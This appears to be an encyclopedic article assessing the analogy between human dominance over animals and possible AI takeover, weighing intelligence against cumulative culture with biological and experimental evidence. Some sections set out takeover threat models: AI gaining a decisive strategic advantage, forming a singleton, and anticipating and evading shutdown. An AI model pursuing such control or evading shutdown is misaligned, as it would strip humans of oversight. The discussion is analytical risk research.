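# Human dominance over other animals as evidence that AI could gain a decisive advantage

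## The argument from human dominance and the reply from culture

The argument from human dominance is an analogy that writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use to explain why advanced machines might be dangerous. Humans control the land, the food supply and often the survival of other animals. They do so, the reasoning goes, because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than humans could come to control humans. But researchers of cultural evolution, who study how knowledge and customs change as they pass from person to person, attribute human power mainly to knowledge that many people have accumulated over many generations. If they are right, the human case may be weaker evidence that a single very clever machine could gain control, and perhaps stronger evidence that large numbers of machines that learn from one another could.

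In this debate, dominance is the ability of one species to get its way when its interests conflict with those of others, including over land and survival. It differs from abundance. Ants outweigh people, but people usually get the land they want for farming. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) puts the dry mass of all living humans at about 100 billion kilograms and that of ants at 300 billion to 3,000 billion. Croplands and pastures cover about 35% of the ice-free land, and on a typical estimate humans take nearly a quarter of the yearly growth of the planet's plants. (Other estimates run from 3% to over 50%, mostly because researchers define the terms differently.)

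### How its users put it

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defines "the gorilla problem" as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and Russell asks how the gorillas feel about that now. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces a passage that states the causal claim directly, that human control over the environment and over other species "is a result of our intelligence". Russell was still using the comparison in a December 2025 interview, according to the summary in Podcasts Distilled's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

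Bostrom also uses gorillas, writing that their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. The fate of humans, he writes, would likewise depend on a machine superintelligence, meaning a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. In a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he noted that chimpanzees are about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, but that this strength has not made them better off. He also used chimpanzees to answer the suggestion that people could switch a dangerous machine off. He argued that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this better than humans do.

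The name "second species" argument comes from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks. Ngo reasons that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, which gives them more control over the world than any other species has. He argues that AIs will eventually surpass people at the tasks people rely on for that control. If the AIs do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo concedes that this short version relies on vague concepts, and he defends a longer one. He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous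 agents with large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given both the shortest version of the argument and some of the most careful criticism of it. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) goes from one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, to the conclusion "That's scary." He likes the argument as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic". In an earlier report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) called the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight" and used it only as background. His estimate of the risk, about 5% by 2070 and later raised to more than 10%, comes from a separate argument with six premises about incentives, the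 difficulty of controlling what AI systems aim at, and deployment.

### The premises and where they can fail

The fullest step-by-step statement is AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a reference page whose main author is the researcher Katja Grace. With its sub-premises numbered separately, the argument runs:

1. Humans dominate other animals: in any conflict over the use of land, human wishes tend to prevail.
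2. The main reason is that humans have superior cognitive abilities.
3. Therefore, if a new "species" arrives whose cognitive abilities exceed those of humans, control over the future will pass out of human hands, and most of the value that the future could have had will be lost.
4. AI will replace humans as the "species" with the most superior cognitive abilities.

The conclusion is that advanced AI poses an existential risk, a threat to humanity's long-term potential.

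Few people dispute that humans dominate other animals, though Carlsmith adds that human control over their fate still has limits. The causal claim in premise 2 is easier to challenge. If intelligence generally brought dominance, more intelligent animals should dominate less intelligent ones elsewhere in nature. AI Impacts gives the counterexample of elephants, which are far more intelligent than moths but do not dominate them in any clear sense. Carlsmith similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A defender can coherently answer that control over other species appears only above some level of intelligence, which humans alone have reached. But if the wide gap between chimpanzees and mice yields no control, then a wide gap between machines and humans is not enough by itself to yield control, and the defender must also say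 which abilities lie in that gap.

Premise 3 contains two predictions, that humans will lose control and that what they value will be lost, and either could be wrong while the other held. The first generalises from one case and leaves out a difference that Carlsmith considers more important than the mice. Chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI. That control may not be good enough, and Carlsmith finds the parallels between evolution and present machine learning "somewhat sobering". The second prediction also requires the assumption that the machines want things that people do not. Ngo states this as one of his four claims. The gorilla comparison leaves it unstated but still needs it, since a species whose fate depends on another may be treated kindly. Bostrom grants that people could in principle build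 a superintelligence that protects human values, but he thinks this looks quite difficult in practice.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as a cognitive ability. The AI Impacts page notes that a calculator does sums better than any human but does not dominate anyone. Ngo avoids this problem by referring only to the tasks by which humans maintain and exert control. Carlsmith lists some of these tasks: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. But the argument then depends on a correct account of where human control comes from. If much of it comes from millions of people storing and sharing knowledge, then an AI that outthinks any one person has not yet matched the source of human power.

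### The culture explanation

That last objection appears briefly on the AI Impacts page, and it is the central claim of a large research literature. Its best-known proponent is Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard and the author of *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Henrich argues that people survive and prosper mainly through social learning, which means acquiring knowledge and skill by watching others, copying them or being taught. Each generation keeps most of what it learned and adds a little. Over generations this produces cumulative culture, a body of knowledge and technique that no individual could have invented alone. Henrich describes a connected population as a collective brain that invents and stores knowledge, and how quickly it does so depends on its size and connections. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, accepts that a single person, unaided and uneducated, would plausibly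 do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

The rival intelligence explanation is that humans dominate other species mainly because individual humans are more intelligent. Comparing it with the culture explanation requires defining individual intelligence narrowly, as what an individual can work out without knowledge taken from others.

Writers on AI risk usually mean something broader by "intelligence". Carlsmith applies the word to a loose cluster of abilities that includes learning, communicating and cooperating, and he adds that people use these abilities in the context of inherited culture and technology. Under that definition, the intelligence explanation already includes much of the culture explanation, so the two hardly conflict. Defining intelligence by its results causes a different problem. The AI researcher Shane Legg defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in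 a wide range of environments. In the discussion under Ngo's report, a reader called Linch objected that this makes intelligence beneficial by definition, when its benefits ought to be an empirical question. The same objection applies to human dominance. Legg's definition would count a species that achieves its goals almost everywhere as intelligent, regardless of how it does so, and "humans dominate because they are intelligent" would then explain very little.

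In *Consciousness*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding frames the disagreement in terms of individual minds. He agrees that humans beat chimpanzees on a wide range of cognitive tasks, but reports that chimpanzees have better working memory and can apparently win at some video games. By his summary, researchers of human uniqueness point instead to language, a strong orientation toward social learning, and a high degree of cooperation within the group. These are all properties of individual brains, but they are of little use to an individual who is alone.

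### What Bostrom wrote about accumulation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains human dominance by culture as well as intelligence, though critics sometimes present him as relying on intelligence alone. In the preface, he credits humanity's dominant position to the distinctive capabilities of the human brain, but adds that a "modest advantage in general intelligence" led to language, technology and complex social organisation, and that the advantage compounded as each generation built on the last. In the first chapter, he lists the cultural accumulation of information among the things humans do far better than other species, and his account of the period after the adoption of agriculture includes a line consistent with Henrich's view, "More people meant more ideas". In the sixth chapter, where he argues that a superintelligence would be powerful, he writes that greater intelligence lets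 humans "transmit culture more efficiently", so that knowledge and technology accumulate.

Bostrom accepts cumulative culture as a fact and treats it as an intermediate cause. He states the order most clearly in his TED talk, where he calls technology the "proximate cause" of present human productivity and the relatively minor changes that made the human mind the "ultimate cause". To illustrate, he compares Kanzi, an ape who mastered about 200 word-like symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. He says their brains are much alike, though Witten's is a little larger and perhaps wired somewhat differently. He argues that the differences cannot be very complicated, because only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor.

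Henrich and Bostrom can therefore agree that the brain changed and that accumulated knowledge followed. They disagree about what the change improved. It may have improved reasoning in general, with better cultural transmission as one of the benefits, or it may have mainly improved the ability to learn from others. In the second case, modern adults' reasoning owes a good deal to what they were taught.

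The other disagreement is about what limits the growth of knowledge. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". Henrich thinks the limits are how many minds there are and how well they are connected. This matters for AI because Bostrom moves from the ultimate cause to a forecast. He argues that if small changes to the mind took humans from broken-off branches to ballistic missiles, further changes to the "substrate of thinking" could also have enormous consequences. The forecast does not follow from the history alone, because a change can be necessary for everything that came after it and still be a one-time threshold, where the large gain comes from crossing it and cannot be repeated.

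### From a species to a single agent

Even if intelligence fully explains human dominance, that does not establish that AI could bring about the outcome that worries many writers. Bostrom calls this outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". In his discussion, one project or one machine holds the advantage. An agent that used it to suppress competitors could form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances. A technology sufficient to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, so a world that nobody can take over is not necessarily safe.

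Human dominance belongs to a species of billions, not to a single agent, and no person or state has ever had complete control of the rest. Gorillas lost their forests to farmers, loggers, hunters and governments who pursued separate ends and often fought one another. The closest historical case that Bostrom offers is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, but did not use this position to form a singleton. Any advantage it had was also over other humans of the same intelligence.

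The analogy therefore most directly supports the conclusion that a population of AI systems might come to dominate humans. To conclude that a single system would, Bostrom needs further premises, which he draws from the history of technology races. One concerns the speed of the takeoff, the transition from human-level to strongly superhuman AI. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any other starts. If it takes decades, several will probably go through it together. Imitation helps the followers. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, among them the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, the lag between the leading superpower and its nearest rival ranged from one to 60 months. But a short lead can be enough if progress accelerates. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project needs nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the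 work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the point of self-improvement in month 15.

The argument from human dominance also needs a claim about unity. In a group of a hundred conspirators, sixty could seize power and shut out the rest, but then thirty-five of the sixty could do the same to the other twenty-five, so everyone has reason to fear being shut out later. Bostrom thinks an AI that is a single unified agent would not have this problem, because its parts need not have preferences of their own. These arguments are serious, but they are independent of the comparison between humans and gorillas, so someone could accept every step of that comparison and still reject all of them.

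Some versions of the worry don't require one actor to dominate the world. Carlsmith's report puts less weight on that scenario than earlier work does, and his argument concerns only whether the power-seeking of many systems could, in aggregate, disempower humanity. He also notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, and that AI systems could form groups and build technology too. Ngo expects the step from one system to many to be short, because a trained model is very easy to copy. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Daniel Filan, he said that people underrate cultural evolution, in which intelligence is spread over many people. He still thought that most of the safety problem arises with a single system, since its copies should be as safe or as dangerous as the original.

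### What could decide between the explanations

Human dominance is a poor test of why humans dominate. Bayes' rule makes the reason exact. If D is the fact that humans dominate other species, I the intelligence explanation and C the culture explanation, then

P(I | D) / P(C | D) = [P(D | I) / P(D | C)] × [P(I) / P(C)].

Both explanations were designed to account for D, and both make it nearly certain. The first ratio on the right is therefore about 1, so learning D hardly changes the odds. More examples of human power, such as cities, particle colliders and open-pit mines, do not help, because either cleverer individuals or a species that accumulates knowledge could be expected to produce them. Humans have both traits, and no other species has either to such a degree, so comparing humans with all other animals cannot separate the effects of the two.

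The useful evidence comes from cases where individual ability and accumulated knowledge do not rise together, and economic history provides a rough example. By Bostrom's figures, human productive capacity in early prehistory took on the order of a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes about ninety minutes. Nobody supposes that brains improved at anything like that rate after 5000 BC, so most of the later increase in human power must have come from something else. This favours the culture explanation for the increase, but leaves open what made accumulation possible.

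Sharper cases vary either individual intelligence or culture while holding the other fixed. Henrich emphasizes stranded explorers, who have ordinary human brains but lack the local knowledge that the people around them depend on. Young children have human brains but have absorbed little culture, so researchers can compare them with apes on the same puzzles. If individual intelligence is the main difference, the children should do much better even on problems that each must solve alone. If the difference lies mainly in social learning, the gap should be small on those problems and larger when the solution has to be learned from someone else. Researchers can also compare populations with similar brains but different sizes or degrees of isolation, and study species that have large brains but little accumulated technique.

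## Comparisons between species and the fossil record

Elephants, apes and crows are much more intelligent than most of the animals around them but accumulate very few techniques. Judging whether their intelligence has brought them any dominance requires a measure of human dominance.

### The extent of human dominance

By weight, people and the animals they keep make up nearly all mammals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36% of mammal biomass (the combined weight of all living individuals), livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals, including whales, at 5%. Researchers have population reports for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model. The wild share could therefore be off by a few percentage points, but it would still be far below 10%.

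This imbalance is recent. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. The human and domesticated total is now about 1,100 million tonnes, and a summary by the Weizmann Institute, where the team works, puts wild mammals at about 60 million. Figures for the distant past are much less certain. Our World in Data reports that wild mammal biomass fell by roughly 85% over 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that people who repeat such comparisons largely ignore how uncertain the starting values are.

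The comparison also depends on which animals are counted. Wild land animals, including invertebrates, outweigh people about ten to one, as Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) note in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. They prefer to multiply a group's weight by the distance it travels in a year. By that measure, humans exceed all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods combined by a factor of about 40. Walking accounts for only about a seventh of the human total and motor vehicles for most of the rest, so much of this lead comes from technology that no individual could have invented alone.

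Land is a closer measure of dominance in this sense, because species compete for it. *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025), from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, puts farmland at 4,800 million hectares in 2023, about a third of the world's land. But a mapping study reported in Down To Earth's *Human activity has adversely altered 25% of Earth's land since 1990* found that 43% of land remained minimally modified by people in 2022.

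Extinctions show human power over other animals' survival. At least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, 80 of them since 1500. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) compared the real loss of species with simulations in which the extinction rate depended on a single variable. Human population size reproduced the loss with 96% accuracy. Global temperature reproduced it with about 64% accuracy, which was not significantly better than a model with a constant extinction rate (59%). The 96% figure may somewhat overstate the evidence for human impact, since population and extinctions both rise towards the present and many rising curves would fit fairly well. The regional timing is more convincing. Extinction rates rose in Australia and the Americas at around the time people arrived, and later in Madagascar, but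 hardly changed in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives).

Large animals have had the heaviest losses. Only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survive, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a 2024 review that attributes the losses mainly to human pressure. Island birds have also had heavy losses. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (2023) estimates that 1,300 to 1,500 bird species have gone extinct, about 12% of the total, though more than half of these extinctions are inferred from gaps in the fossil record. Other groups have lost much less. Wiens and Saban found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) have died out in the past 500 years, mostly mammals and birds (*Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are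 rare, localized, and decelerated*, 2025). Ray-finned fishes lost four genera, or 0.08%.

Driving another species extinct is an imperfect sign that a species is achieving its goals, though. Hunters who wiped out a prey species probably did not intend to, and they lost a source of meat.

### Intelligence elsewhere in nature

No other intelligent animal has had effects on this scale. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of chimpanzees, which live alongside leopards and lions. These cats are presumably less intelligent, but they kill chimpanzees fairly often. This is a better counterexample than the usual ones, elephants beside moths and chimpanzees beside mice, because those animals seldom compete and there may be no conflict to win. The post's author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no region where the smartest kind of animal controls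 the local ecosystem.

The history of elephants is similar. Andermann and colleagues count 17 species in the elephant order 126,000 years ago and two today. The intelligence of elephants and their relatives did not give them control over their own survival.

Biologists have tested a weaker claim, that larger brains help animals survive. They usually measure brain size relative to what is normal for an animal of that weight, which is only a rough proxy for intelligence. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol et al., 2007) compared adult death rates in more than 300 wild populations of 220 bird species and found lower mortality in species with relatively larger brains.

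Introductions of species to new places are closer to an experiment. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) found in *Smart Moves* that amphibians and reptiles that established themselves after being introduced had larger brains for their body size than those that failed. This held in six of seven world regions, but not in Australasia. Among the 247 introduced bird species covered in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021), those with more innovative behaviour established themselves more often (t = 3.1, p = 0.002).

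But the effect does not appear everywhere. Among parrots in the United States, brain size made no detectable difference (p = 0.341), and only the time since a species first arrived mattered, according to a model that *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* (2023) calls cursory. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (2018) looks at birds that reached remote islands without human help. It compares 121 families and finds that those with larger brains were no more likely to include island species. Pigeons and rails are common colonisers, as are crows and parrots. Island birds do have relatively large brains, but mostly because larger brains evolved after their ancestors arrived.

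The studies conflict on extinction. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. The living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar body weight. Much of that gap reflects ancestry, since some small-brained orders, such as the one that includes the giant ground sloths, lost almost all their large members. The difference fell to 53% when the researchers allowed for differences between orders, and to 14% when they corrected for the whole family tree. Body weight mattered most. With ancestry already in the model, it explained 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

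Other researchers have found the opposite among living mammals. David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart reports that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found a higher risk of extinction in larger-brained mammals, because large brains lengthen pregnancy, delay weaning and limit litter size. He cites the result in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a wider attack on the value of intelligence. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (2026) also links greater brain mass to greater risk under threats such as farming and hunting, but heavier animals tend to have heavier brains, which makes the result harder to interpret.

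Both findings could be right, because a large brain may help an individual animal live longer while making its species slower to replace its losses. But these studies measure survival, and a bird can thrive in a new country by finding food and raising chicks, without controlling any other species. The studies don't show that control rises gradually with brain size, so the case for a threshold somewhere above chimpanzees needs other evidence.

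### Longevity as the measure of success

Klotz doubts that general intelligence is much of an advantage. He argues that people judge success by technology and control of the environment, which their own intelligence produces, and then conclude that intelligence is the key to success. He proposes a more neutral measure, how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Cyanobacteria, a group of microbes that put oxygen into the atmosphere, have existed for at least 2.7 billion years.

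He adds that mass extinctions do not seem to have spared the more intelligent animals. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out, and small bodies, broad diets and burrowing or aquatic habits helped the survivors. Mammal brains grew larger only afterwards. He also notes that only humans have created threats to their own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons.

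The comparison of ages is lopsided because it sets cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs, which are groups of many species, against the single species *Homo sapiens*, whose line of ancestors goes back as far as theirs. Klotz concedes that his comparison suffers from survivorship bias, because the ancient lineages available for study are the ones that happened to last. He also acknowledges that no species in past mass extinctions could foresee an asteroid and deflect it.

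A more basic limitation of the argument, when applied to AI risk, is that a species can survive for a long time without controlling its rivals. Sharks have existed for over 400 million years and came through at least four of the five largest mass extinctions, but this does not protect them from people. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the biomass of fish and marine mammals in the upper ocean is at least 40% lower than in 1850, mainly because of commercial fishing and whaling. Similarly, an AI system that took control from humans and destroyed itself a century later would do badly on Klotz's measure, but humans would still have lost control.

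Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant. His point about self-made threats depends on this, since only a very powerful species could endanger itself in this way. His evidence also cannot show whether intelligence or culture explains this dominance, because he counts cumulative cultural learning as part of general intelligence.

### Why hominid brains grew

Another approach is to use fossils to ask whether human ancestors benefited from extra thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that they did. His argument starts from the fact that an animal can spend energy on its brain, its immune system or any other organ. If a little more energy produced more offspring when spent on immunity than on the brain, natural selection would favour moving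 energy to immunity until the two returns were about equal.

The return on the brain has two parts. Let E be the energy that goes to the brain, C the amount of useful thinking it does, and W the animal's reproductive success. Then

dW/dE = (dC/dE) × (dW/dC).

The first factor is how much more thinking an animal gets from an extra unit of energy, and the second is how much more reproductive success it gets from an extra unit of thinking.

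The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose that a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%. If more thinking brings little further benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should save the energy. But hominid brains grew, and human brains are now about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Economists know this pattern as the Jevons paradox, in which cheaper lighting leads people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky concludes that, over the course of hominid evolution, larger brains still did appreciably more thinking and more thinking still led to appreciably more descendants.

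He does not claim to know how large the returns were. He also thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how their brains work. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough, the evolution of modern humans from the small-brained *Australopithecus* would probably have taken much less than five million years.

The inference has a gap, because a brain can also grow when energy becomes easier to obtain. Klotz describes a hypothesis that better food allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for the brain. Cooking and grinding, which people learn from others, may have contributed to this. If so, cultural knowledge helped supply the energy for the larger brain. A weaker form of Yudkowsky's conclusion still holds, since selection would have favored other uses of the spare energy if extra thinking had been worthless.

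The argument does not establish which kind of thinking natural selection favoured. By the same logic, the brain could have grown because it helped people solve problems alone, learn from others, or outwit one another. Yudkowsky thinks human brains are mostly adapted to outwitting other people. An individual who outwits its neighbours may leave more descendants without giving its species any more power over other animals.

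### Large brains without dominance

Neanderthals complicate the claim that dominance depends on brain size. Their brains were as large as those of modern humans, and perhaps larger, but they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Yudkowsky concludes only that selection for larger brains as such had not been strong in recent human evolution.

Defenders of the intelligence explanation can argue that Neanderthal brains were large but worked less well. That may be true, but it is hard to test because skulls preserve the size and outer shape of a brain and very little of its wiring. Defenders of the culture explanation can point to genetic evidence suggesting that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, which would have had fewer people to invent things and fewer to learn from. However, small populations are also more vulnerable to inbreeding,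 disease and bad luck, so the replacement of Neanderthals does not show by itself that modern humans knew more.

A second difficulty is that modern humans existed for a long time before they became dominant. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post, says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that technologies which greatly increased their power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The second date is probably too late, judging by the extinction record.

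| Approximate time | Development | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* appears | Klotz |
| 77,000 years ago | Symbolic behaviour appears in the archaeological record | Klotz |
| 64,000 to 32,000 years ago | Mammal extinction rates first rise worldwide | Andermann and colleagues |
| 10,000 years ago | Agriculture begins | Klotz |
| 1850s | Humans and their domesticated mammals weigh about as much as all wild mammals | Greenspoon and colleagues |

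Genetic data from surviving species support the third date. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) reconstructs the population histories of 139 living species of large animals from their genomes. Declines became universal between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the worldwide expansion of *Homo sapiens* explains the pattern better than changes in climate do. People therefore had great power over large animals well before they began farming. Still, *Homo sapiens* had existed for at least 236,000 years, nearly four-fifths of its history, before extinction rates first rose worldwide.

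That delay may partly be an artefact of geography. The first rise overlaps with the arrival of people in Australia, where animals had never encountered human hunters. African animals had evolved alongside hominins, so an earlier increase in human power there could have caused few extinctions. The 2024 review of megafauna extinctions also mentions emerging evidence that the losses began under earlier hominins.

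Even so, the delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sufficiently clever animal soon takes over. It is less of a problem for Bostrom's account, in which a modest mental advantage compounds through technology. Suppose, for illustration, that a population's technical knowledge doubles every 10,000 years. After 30 doublings, or 300,000 years, it is about a billion times as great, and half of it was added in the last 10,000 years. Steady compounding therefore looks like a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise. But people in this example have much the same brains at the beginning and at the end, so accumulated knowledge accounts for the entire billionfold difference between them.

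### One case, seen from the inside

Only one living species dominates the others, and a single case fits several explanations besides intelligence and accumulated knowledge. Commenters on the LessWrong post also point to large-scale cooperation, better weapons, and shelter and food storage, and one asks whether luck and geography played a part. A single case also cannot show where a threshold lies, because any point between chimpanzees and humans fits equally well.

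Dividing the credit among several causes is no easier. Yudkowsky compares it to an investment portfolio that returned 20% in a year. The more of that return came from stocks, the less can have come from bonds. By the same reasoning, people who attribute part of the invention of nuclear weapons to large populations or to writing cannot also attribute that part to better brains. He then raises the objection that these causes depend on one another. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. When an outcome needs both causes, researchers cannot determine each one's share from history alone, which is one reason to give apes and children the same tests.

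Earlier hominins might serve as a second case. When Andermann and colleagues replaced the population of *Homo sapiens* with that of the whole genus *Homo*, their model still reproduced mammal extinctions with 90% accuracy. But this is not an independent test, because the earlier species were close relatives that shared many of the traits in question, and the combined population includes *Homo sapiens*.

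There is also a selection effect. Only a species much like humans would ask why it dominates the others. Let q be the probability that a species with human-like intelligence becomes dominant. If only dominant species ask the question, then

P(the asker's species is dominant | q) = 1

whether q is 0.9 or 0.001. Human success therefore gives no information about q. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the evolution of intelligence itself, since on planets where it never evolves, nobody is there to notice.

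The selection effect guarantees that anyone asking the question belongs to a successful species, but it does not determine when extinctions rose or what happened to other intelligent species, so evidence about these is still useful. Neanderthals may count as an observable failure. If so, that failure has a probability of 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.1 when q is 0.9, so it favours the lower value by five to one. This evidence is weak, and it is weaker still if Neanderthals would have become dominant had modern humans not arrived first.

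## Experiments with apes, children and groups of adults

Researchers have tried to separate individual intelligence from social learning by giving apes and young children the same problems. Other experiments follow groups, or chains of people who pass a task from one to the next, to find out what allows a technique to improve.

### One set of tests for three species

The best-known comparison of apes and children comes from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two hypotheses. The general intelligence hypothesis is that larger brains make people better at every kind of thinking, so children should beat apes by a similar margin on all tasks. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans evolved special skills for communicating with and learning from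 others, and that children use these to learn other cognitive skills. If so, very young children should be ahead only on social tasks.

The team tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia. Each subject spent three to five hours, spread over several days, on 16 unfamiliar tasks. Ten tasks were about the physical world and included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, and using a rattle to work out where food was. The other six were about other individuals and included solving a problem after watching someone else solve it, following a person's gaze, and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

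The table gives the percentage of correct responses that Herrmann and colleagues report.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

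Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis. Their study is now standard evidence for the culture explanation, and some writers cite it in debates about how suddenly AI could improve.

The tie on causality depends on a single task, in which the subject had to pull in a reward with a stick. Each subject had one attempt, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged about 80% and chimpanzees about 63%. Without the stick task, children would lead by about five percentage points on the physical tasks as a whole. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that children did better on most of the causality tasks. They suggest that humans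 may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be an advantage in reasoning as well as in social learning.

The largest gap, 86% against 10%, comes from only three trials per subject. In one trial, the reward was inside a plastic tube, and the apes bit the tube while the toddlers copied the solution they had been shown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Herrmann and colleagues later explained that apes are skilled social learners but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children more often copy the exact method they are shown. Tomasello (2018), a member of the team, recalls an early conclusion that chimpanzees reproduce the result of an action and children reproduce the action itself, but says that later research qualified it.

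This difference in copying fidelity could still matter a great deal. A learner who notices only that a tube can be opened has to work out how to open it. That is manageable for a tube but would work badly for a long recipe in which several steps have no visible purpose. Even with the social learning trials excluded, children scored about 20 percentage points higher than chimpanzees on the social tasks.

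### Human testers, captivity and upbringing

A human gave every test, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. De Waal, Boesch, Horner and Whiten (2008) argued in a letter, *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, that this would matter little for problems about objects but a great deal for social ones. The children also heard spoken instructions and had a parent beside them who might have given unintended cues, while the apes were alone, confined and facing a member of another species. They cited experiments in which apes learned techniques from other apes and passed them on accurately within and between groups.

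Herrmann and colleagues replied to de Waal and colleagues that only the tester's species could explain why the apes fell behind on social tasks alone, since the other differences in testing, such as the use of words and a parent's presence, applied to both kinds of task. They had measured how readily each subject approached unfamiliar people and objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and shyness did not predict social scores in any species. The one earlier study that directly compared human and ape demonstrators had found no difference. This evidence answers the objection about testers fairly well, but the rest of the reply assumes that words and a parent's presence help equally with both kinds of task. They could easily help more when the task is to understand a person.

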